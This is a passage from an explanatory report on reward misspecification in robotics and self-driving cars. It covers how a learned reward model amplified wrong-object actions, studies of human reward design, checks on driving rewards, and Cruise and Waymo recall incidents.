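π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Training thus multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If we add up the attempts that end in outcome c, such as opening the wrong drawer, that outcome's new share is

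p(c) = p₀(c) · M(c) / M

Here p₀(c) is its original share, M(c) is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's attempts with that outcome, and M is the same average over all its attempts. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, which gives

M(c) / M ≈ 1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all attempts) / β

An outcome therefore becomes more common when its mean reward is above the average of the attempts it is compared with. In the drawer task, each attempt is compared with all the others. The average reward was only 0.32, because most attempts opened neither drawer far enough and scored low.

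The next table works through these figures. It assumes for simplicity that every attempt scores the average for its outcome.

| Outcome | Mean score | Starting share | Share if β = 1 | Share if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 23.2% | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14.1% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.8% | 58.5% | 47.4% |

Both outcomes that involve an open drawer become more common, replacing attempts that achieve little. Training would begin to discourage wrong-drawer failures only if Robometer scored them below 0.32, about half the score it gave them.

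When Luo and colleagues applied the formula to the individual scores, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. Across the eight training runs, success rose by an average of 10.0 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.2. The formula may have underestimated the failures because it can only reweight what the starting policy already does, while training also creates new behaviour.

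Stronger optimisation can also reduce success. A small β puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring attempts, and in a second drawer layout, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-drawer failures. In a restricted version of the experiment, the policy stayed fixed and training could only choose among 24 sets of random numbers that the policy used to generate movements. After one such run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

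In the formula, a stronger penalty on unfamiliar behaviour means a larger β, which makes the change smaller but does not reverse it. Such penalties worked well in the traffic and pandemic simulators, where the reference policies seldom misbehaved, but this robot was already opening the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven.

### Why the usual checks passed

The reward model Robometer passed two checks that engineers commonly run. It gave successes higher scores than failures, and the robot's success rate rose during training.

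A common measure for the first check is the chance that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's result was 0.85 on the starting policy's attempts, where 0.5 would be guessing. But wrong-drawer failures made up only 17 per cent of the failures. Against these, Robometer's result was 0.54, barely better than a coin toss, while against the other failures it was 0.91. The overall figure is the weighted average:

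0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76. An average barely reflects a small group of cases, even when training will make those cases common. Fluri and colleagues' theorem that a learned reward can have low average error and still lead to high regret concerns the same weakness.

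The success rate rose because training turned some unproductive attempts into successes. In the second drawer layout, the researchers compared the same starting positions before and after five training runs. Of the attempts that had achieved little before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. An engineer who recorded only "success" and "failure" would have seen steady improvement and missed the shift to wrong-drawer failures.

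Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it, across three simulated tasks, and concluded that accuracy on stored videos is a useful guide. It may well be a useful guide to the success rate, but an engineer can't tell from it what the robot does in the attempts that still fail.

### Swapping two cubes

In the drawer task, the fault was already present in the training environment, and a person watching the videos could have seen it. A second task is closer to an edge case, because the same reward model was harmful in one layout but not in another.

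The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube of nearly the same red stood beside it. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, whichever cube was there, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from what the researchers call the second position:

| Cube on the block | Taken from first position | Taken from second position |
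|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

With the target in the first position and the decoy in the second, a correct stack averaged 0.55 and a wrong one 0.67, so the rule predicted that training would lead to more wrong stacks. With the cubes swapped, a correct stack averaged 0.73 and a wrong one 0.52, so the rule predicted no increase. Luo and colleagues made both predictions before they trained the robot.

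Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts in the first arrangement and fell from 18 per cent to zero in the swapped one. When the researchers trained on the simulator's record of whether the correct cube was on the block, wrong stacks disappeared in both arrangements, so the task was learnable.

An engineer who had tested Robometer only in the swapped arrangement would have found no problem and had no obvious reason to test the other one. The experiment shows that a reward model can work in one arrangement and fail in another. Because it trained separate policies for each arrangement, it doesn't show how a single trained policy would behave if someone moved the cubes after release.

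The prediction also depended on knowing which behaviors compete with each other. In the swapped arrangement, wrong stacks scored 0.52, above the average of 0.34 for all attempts. If the researchers had used that average, as they did for the drawers, they would have predicted an increase that did not occur. They avoided this by studying how the starting policy chose its cubes. With a less predictable policy, an engineer might not know which comparison to make.

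### A check before training

An engineer can use the rule to test a reward model before any training. The engineer lets the starting policy attempt the task, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and has the reward model score them all. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the other attempts, that is a warning that training will make those failures more common.

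The researchers needed between 120 and 512 attempts for the check, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator or a person watching the videos can supply the labels. The check was correct in all nine of the main studies, and in seven of them the researchers had made the prediction before training. It also gave a warning on video from the real Franka arm, where wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59 and all attempts averaged 0.10.

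The check can miss edge cases because the engineer must already have thought of a wrong outcome to label it, and the starting policy must produce that outcome at least occasionally. An engineer using the check would have had no warning about the humanoid that learned to slide on its hips if the starting policy had never done so. Swapping two cubes can also change the result, so an engineer would have to repeat the check for each layout that might matter.

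### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also found a way to repair the reward in simulation. After each attempt, the program recreates the eight moments that Robometer will score. It leaves the robot and the objects named in the instruction where they were, returns every other object to its starting position, and renders the pictures again. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new pictures show that drawer in its starting position.

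With these edited pictures, the average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while that of successes barely fell. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's measure. In the harmful cube arrangement, wrong stacks disappeared and correct ones rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the Franka arm, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 10.8 per cent of trials with the repaired reward and 24.2 per cent with the original.

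Rendering the pictures a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler repair, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, made the drawer task nearly impossible. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot also nudged another drawer, and training with this rule reduced the successes to 25 out of 512 attempts.

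Another option was to multiply Robometer's score by the score from a small program trained on labelled attempts to recognise success. In the second drawer layout, this raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. This method needs labels for each task, though, which a general reward model is supposed to make unnecessary.

The picture-editing repair removes the credit for moving the wrong object, but it also hides any damage. If the robot knocked over a vase that the instruction did not mention, the vase would be standing again in the pictures that Robometer scored. The drawer results are consistent with this. The repaired reward gives the robot no reason to leave the upper drawer alone, and the share of all attempts, successful or not, in which the robot pulled that drawer further out rose by 4.7 points, compared with 15.7 points under the original reward.

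### Do other reward models have the same weakness?

According to Luo and colleagues, Robometer's developers had shown that RoboReward, a competing reward model, gave high scores to robots that acted on the wrong object, and that these scores reinforced the mistake during training. Luo and colleagues then found the same weakness in Robometer. They recommend training reward models on more examples of the right action applied to the wrong object.

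RoboReward was trained partly on successful videos paired with altered instructions. Yet when the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave attempts that opened the middle drawer an average grade of 4.91 out of 5, slightly higher than the 4.83 it gave attempts that opened the top one. Its training videos may have included too few scenes with two similar objects.

A broader test comes from Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots and marked the moments when the robot made progress or lost it, for instance by dropping an object. They then checked whether 27 reward models and general-purpose AI models could detect these changes. For the three reward models discussed here, the results for setbacks were as follows:

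| Reward model | Setbacks it detected | Share of its reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward (4 billion parameters) | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer (4 billion parameters) | 26% | 18% |
| SOLE-R1 (8 billion parameters) | 49% | 15% |

SOLE-R1 detected the most setbacks, but most of its reports were false alarms. RoboReward's five-grade scale was too coarse to register most changes. The general-purpose models detected dropped objects far more often than objects put in the wrong place, which look like progress unless checked against the instruction. Specialised reward models responded to wrong placements more often, and Robometer's response was among the clearest, but none of them detected more than half of these errors. None of the models could indicate that the camera had missed the decisive moment.

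The same reward models did better when they only had to pick out good attempts afterwards. The tenth of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest contained about twice the share of fully completed tasks that a random selection would. Liang and colleagues argue that the harder a policy optimises against a reward model, the more accurate the model has to be, so a model good enough for sorting videos may not be good enough for training a robot.

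Schroeder and colleagues report that SOLE-R1 is much harder to exploit than the general-purpose models they compared it with. The setback test does not show whether this is true, because no policy trained on its scores. Luo and colleagues did not test SOLE-R1, so it is unclear whether the model would also reward a robot for opening the wrong drawer.

### How far the wrong-object result extends

The full training experiments cover two simulated tasks, with between one and eight training runs per reward, and only the drawer task was also run on a real robot. There, the difference in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and the simulator's measure was 14.2 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 25, which makes the direction of the difference fairly certain but leaves its size uncertain.

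The researchers chose scenes likely to expose Robometer's errors, though nobody had planted those errors. The upper drawer stood partly open, and the decoy cube was almost the same colour as the target. The stacking policy had also learned from demonstrations in which half the stacks used the decoy. A robot shown only correct demonstrations would probably make fewer such mistakes at the start, so training would have fewer to amplify.

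Even in these scenes, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 29 combinations of task, reward, learning method and decoy colour that Luo and colleagues tried in the restricted version of the experiment. With LIV, an older reward model that compares the last picture with the instruction, these failures increased in none of six drawer runs but in all four stacking runs with a blue decoy. The same four LIV policies showed no clear increase when the decoy was nearly red.

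## Studies of how people design rewards

Engineers still write many robot rewards by hand, and they mostly judge a reward by watching how a robot trained on it behaves. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twelve of them had most recently designed one for a robotics task. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Eighteen had watched the trained agent to judge the reward, and seven had caught the agent using a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

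Fifteen of the 24 respondents had started, at least in part, from a reward someone else had written. The weights in such a reward suited another project's environments, and the new user may not know what those environments were. The respondents were volunteers from two companies and two universities, so these shares are only a rough guide to the profession.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward. More than half were PhD students, and all had either worked with reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to train a simulated agent on a task called Hungry-Thirsty.

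The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to be hungry on as few of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry on any step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. Thirst returns with a probability of 10 per cent per step, and the agent has to go back to the water to drink. A good agent therefore travels back and forth between the two corners.

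The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have expressed the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 29 of the 30 participants added something to guide the agent, such as a bonus for not being thirsty.

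The researchers then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its hunger-free time with the best possible. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 participants had therefore written a reward that worked in the easy layouts but failed in the hard ones. The opposite-corner layout is an edge case for those 11 rewards, and their errors were unintentional.

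Participants could easily miss the hard layout, with food and water in opposite corners, when testing their rewards. The program picked new corners each time a participant trained an agent, and 8 of the 12 possible placements put the food and water in adjacent corners. A participant who trained only one agent on the final reward therefore had a two-in-three chance of not seeing the hard layout. Someone who did see it could have blamed the learning algorithm for the poor result.

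The first 12 participants were given a six-by-six grid, and only four of them wrote a reward that worked in the hard layout. After watching them struggle, the researchers reduced the grid to four by four, and 10 of the remaining 18 succeeded.

### Judging one step at a time

Most participants (83 per cent) set the rewards for the four states by judging how good each state was on its own. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get 1, being both was worst and should get −1, and the other two states should fall in between. But the agent maximises its total reward over all steps, so a modest reward it can collect on every step may be worth more than a large one it has to travel for. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned anything like this.

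One participant submitted a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. This ranking of states looks sensible. To see how the agent behaves under this reward, suppose that thirst always returns ten steps after the agent leaves the water, which is about the average. On the small grid, the food is three steps from the water in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest.

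| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Eat until thirsty | 7 × 1 = 7 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 3 × (−0.05) = −0.15 | 9 × (−0.05) = −0.45 |
| Total for the round trip | 8.35 in 13 steps | 5.05 in 19 steps |
| Staying at the water for as long | 13 × 0.5 = 6.5 | 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 |

The agent earns more by going to eat if the food is close, but if the food is far away, it earns more by standing at the water and going hungry for the whole run. Booth and colleagues reached the same conclusion with random thirst, finding that this reward works when food and water are in adjacent corners and fails when they are in opposite ones.

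During the session, the same participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. The participant's submitted reward function still includes one, perhaps because the layouts that came up had not exposed the problem.

The study is good evidence that trained people make this mistake, but the rate of 11 in 30 may not apply to robots in use. A professional team would have more than an hour, and more at stake than the study's $10 bonus for a top-ten result. However, a real robot's reward usually has more than four numbers, and its environment varies in more ways than the position of two corners.

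### Rewards that suit only one learning algorithm

Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to the software the designer is using. Booth and colleagues built 5,196 rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty task by giving each state one of nine values and dropping obviously wrong combinations. They trained ten agents on each reward and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again.

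The ranking of rewards before a change in training settings had almost no relation to the ranking after it. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. With one reward, agents averaged about 6 hunger-free steps per run at a discount factor of 0.99 and 47 at 0.8. Comparisons between four algorithms, using 107 rewards that participants had written, gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, because each position in a ranking depends on only ten training runs.

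In most of these failures, the agent probably learned slowly or not at all, and an engineer who switched algorithms would notice that on the first day. So they are weaker evidence about late discovery than the opposite-corner layout is.

The researchers looked for the same problem among the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had rejected a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the rejected reward gave about 28 hunger-free steps per run and the chosen one gave 0.2.

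This figure probably overstates the problem. "Clearly better" meant a difference of only 4 steps in a run of 200, and a participant's choice had to hold up under all three algorithms. When the researchers averaged over the algorithms instead, the share was 11 of 24. They also replaced the participants' own algorithms and settings with standard ones. The participants knew that the contest would judge their reward, algorithm and settings together, so a reward that worked only with the participant's own algorithm was not a mistake under the contest's rules.

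### Published rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied the rewards in ten of them in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information. Only one of the ten publications had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

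"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight sanity checks for a reward function. One tests whether the function scores a car that stays parked higher than a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, as almost everyone would.

The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how the check works:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

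Here Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in kilometres per hour, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms are changes in how much of the car is on the pavement and in the oncoming lane. Knox and colleagues assume a one-kilometre route and a car that is doing 60 kilometres per hour when it leaves its lane and crashes at the halfway point. Its total is

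500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 × 1 − 2 × 0 − 2 × 1 ≈ 501

The parked car scores 0 points, and the car that crashes scores 501. The penalty for wrecking the car is 0.00002 points, which the car recovers by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

This flaw doesn't show on an ordinary road, because a car that completes the trip scores 1,003. It matters in edge cases where the car cannot complete the trip, such as when the road is blocked. If we extend the calculation to an obstacle at the halfway point, a car that stops safely behind it scores 500, because braking loses the 3 points it gained by speeding up. A car that hits the obstacle at full speed scores 501, and the collision ends the run before the car can lose more points.

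A larger penalty may only shift the failure to longer routes, where a designer who tested only short ones would miss it. If the designers deducted 600 points for a crash, the crash on the one-kilometre route would score −99 and the reward would pass the check. But the points for progress grow with distance while the penalty stays the same, so a crash halfway along a two-kilometre route would score 401 and the reward would fail.

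Knox and colleagues could apply the check to nine of the ten rewards, and in seven the crash scored higher than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing game, where crashes are less serious. Excluding it leaves six failures out of eight.

The two rewards that passed still allowed a great deal of risk. One was for crossing a road junction, where a crash scores −10.1, waiting until time runs out scores −1, and a successful crossing scores 0.8. To find how much risk this reward tolerates, we look for the probability of success p at which crossing and waiting are equally good:

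0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

The solution is p ≈ 0.83, so a car that crashes on one crossing in seven scores better on average than a car that waits. Under this reward, a car can crash as often as every 0.11 kilometres before waiting scores better, compared with about every kilometre under the other reward. Even the lower rate is about 2,000 times the crash rate the researchers roughly estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

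Designers have a reason to keep the penalty for crashing low. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may teach it that never moving is safest. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty to its full value as the car improves. Otherwise, a penalty chosen to help an untrained policy also shapes how the trained policy drives.

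Another check is for terms that reward a way of driving instead of its results. Thirteen of the 19 publications had at least one, such as a bonus for staying in the middle of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The habits these terms encourage usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also penalizes a car for changing lanes to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The researchers studied eight of these papers closely, and none gave a guarantee that the added terms were safe, like the one Ng and colleagues proved for potentials.

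All eight research teams who described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final agent for longer than the agents they use to tune the reward. If so, the final agent optimises the reward harder than any of the tuning agents did. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest that trial and error had already removed them.

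The scores in these comparisons are simple sums, but nearly all the teams discounted later rewards in training, so the cars were not trained to maximise exactly these totals. The checks also show which behaviour a reward favours, without showing that any trained car learned to crash. Most of the rewards were designed for research in simulators. Companies may use better rewards on the road or add separate safety rules, but a review of published papers cannot show whether they do.

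### Checking rewards automatically

A later paper, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), found similar weaknesses in driving rewards. The simplest safety terms give the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Many rewards encourage a fixed target speed, usually the speed limit, regardless of traffic or weather. Designers generally wrote each reward for one kind of driving, such as merging or changing lanes, and none of the reviewed papers adjusted the reward to the driving context.

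As of 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues had found no comprehensive automatic framework for validating driving rewards. They found only the manual checks by Knox and colleagues, and considered it impractical to find by hand every way a reward encourages bad behaviour in a task as complex as driving. They suggest building on programs that generate dangerous traffic scenes. The program by He and Dragan, which they also tried with expert designers, is a step in this direction because it proposes new roads, but a person must still correct the reward.

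### Measuring agreement with a person's choices

People often find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to put a number on either. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of recorded behaviours, and a program checks whether the reward puts each pair in the same order. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

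(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means the opposite order throughout.

In their example, a successful drive earns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, more than the parked car, but a person would probably rather leave the car parked. These four options make six pairs, and the reward's ranking differs from the person's on only that one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Comparing only a crash with a parked car would not have revealed this mismatch.

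To test the coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners pairs of ready-made rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty task and asked which one better matched a ranking of 12 recorded runs. Participants picked the reward that trained the better agent 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent when they also saw a chart of the rankings. They found the work easier with the coefficient. Using it alone, they took about half as long on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The timings left out the work a person would need to do to produce the ranking, which in the study came from the task's true score.

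Choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than writing one. So for *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set a reward's eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. One of the researchers had judged which landing was better in each pair of video clips. All participants could see how their reward scored each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient.

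The researchers then trained agents on the finished rewards. With the coefficient, an average of 63 per cent of landings reached the pad, compared with 20 per cent without it. The individual results varied enormously:

| Group | Landings on the pad for each participant's reward |
|---|---|
| With the coefficient | 100%, 100%, 99%, 60%, 17%, 0% |
| Without it | 99%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |

The difference is statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. One more success in the smaller group would have halved the gap. Participants who saw the coefficient reported a lower mental workload, but they revised their weights almost as often, an average of 44 times compared with 50 for those who did not see it.

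A high coefficient did not guarantee a good reward either. One participant's reward had a coefficient of 0.68 but never produced a landing on the pad, while another's had 0.62 and always did. Muslimani and colleagues also had a program fit the weights directly to all 148 of the researcher's comparisons. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for agents trained on the reward that comes with Lunar Lander.

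The coefficient depends on which behaviours the person compares. Muslimani and colleagues warn that a narrow selection may hide disagreements about other behaviours, and recommend using recordings of agents that behave in clearly different ways. For a self-driving car, the designer would also have to include different roads. If none of the recordings showed a blocked road, a reward that favoured hitting the obstacle could still have a coefficient of 1.

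## Incidents with robots in public and domestic use

Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues checked came from simulator research. Companies whose robots operate among the public rarely publish what those robots optimise. It may be a reward used in training, a cost function that a planner minimises (a reward with the sign reversed) or a set of hand-written rules. Most of the incidents below are therefore analogies to reward misspecification, not proven instances of it.

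The best-documented cases involve self-driving cars, because US rules require manufacturers to file a public report when they recall a vehicle. Mishaps with home robots rarely lead to a published investigation.

### A robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran her over and stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about six metres. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

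| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The taxi's software predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane; the taxi keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane; braking now would have avoided contact |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
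| 5.8 | A slipping wheel triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after every collision, the car's software chose whether to pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It often chose to pull over, which makes sense after a scrape in a busy lane, where a stationary car is a hazard. In this incident, the software classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

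Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. These errors point to perception as the main cause. The car was already able to respond by staying put, and it would probably have done so if the software had recognised what had happened.

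Perception errors don't as easily explain why the taxi moved with so little information. The software had identified a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact and then lost track of her. The taxi moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping, although remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for blocking a lane for a minute and 100,000 points for dragging someone. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is below about 1 in 100,000, and an estimate that low is hard to justify just after a pedestrian has vanished at the front bumper. We don't know whether Cruise's software weighed these risks. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

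Before the crash, the taxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A cost function that penalised only predicted collisions would produce this behaviour, but so could a hand-written rule.

The recall covered software dating back to October 2021, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for two years. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 16 million to 160 million kilometres. If each of its 950 recalled cars drove 160 kilometres a day, the fleet would have one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

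The remote staff saw and heard the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team learned of it only early the next morning. The company then showed journalists a video that ended at the moment of impact. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later acknowledged that this was partly because the regulator said the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless fleet and wrote a software update that would have kept the car stationary. Eleven employees left, including the chief executive, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

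Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the system apparently worked as built in a situation its builders had not allowed for. Some Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical". But the evidence comes from the company's side. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. Exponent's report is also heavily redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

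### Robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses

Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and to stay stopped while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

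Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This caused no trouble around stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

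This closely resembles a badly weighted reward. The cars had two goals, staying stopped for the bus and keeping out of its way, and the second could override the first. According to Waymo, the resulting behaviour appeared only after the August release. The cup robot's penalty for passing close to people was similarly harmless until the robot reached a narrow hall. In Waymo's case, a change elsewhere in the software exposed the problem, while the roads and buses stayed the same. To catch it, Waymo's engineers would have had to repeat their school-bus tests after updating a different function. Waymo did not disclose whether the priority came from a hand-written rule, a cost function or training.

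The release reached most cars in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, but its engineers identified the cause only in October. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

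The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses to record illegal passes. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 by Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in total. We can't tell from these figures whether Waymo cars or human drivers are more likely to pass a stopped bus, because we don't know how often each meets one.

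Five of the Waymo passes came after the company told the district on 5 November that the updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven buses in the district's parking lot, but two or three more violations followed. The test may not have reproduced the traffic that set off the behaviour.

At least one later case of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms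 were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The Waymo car's behaviour resembled that in the recall, but here it followed a wrong answer from a person. A reward that correctly penalised passing a stopped school bus would not have prevented it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It had found that most of the school bus safety violations it identified happened after Waymo finished its software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later violations, and has not concluded that the update failed. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported. NHTSA marked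 the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the update helped.

### Construction zones, flood water and a red light

In another recall, Waymo came closest to admitting a weighting error. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars may have been "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

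A simple cost function shows how the wrong priority could go unnoticed. Suppose a planner adds 8 points to a route's cost for passing close to a hazard and 5 for driving between cones. When the cones are the only problem, the car stays in its lane. When there is also debris in that lane, it drives into the construction zone because that route costs 3 points less. A designer who tested debris and cones separately would see good behaviour in both tests.

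These numbers are invented, and it is unclear from Waymo's wording whether its planner made any such trade-off. The report does not distinguish cars that gave the zone too little priority from cars that failed to recognise it. Waymo's update changed both how cars prioritise construction zones and how they recognise them, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Even if the problem disappears, it will therefore be unclear which fault caused it.

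Waymo had already attempted a remedy before the May events. In April, six of its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and the company had restricted freeway driving until the cars could better recognize closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the May events and began resuming service on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a speed limit of 64 km/h, slowed down and drove in. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a lane that could be too flooded to cross. The case resembles that of the car whose designer forgot wet roads, but this car responded to the water. Its penalty for entering a flood may have been too low, or it may have misjudged the depth. While developing a permanent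 fix, Waymo began to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This restriction reduces the danger but does not show which explanation is right.

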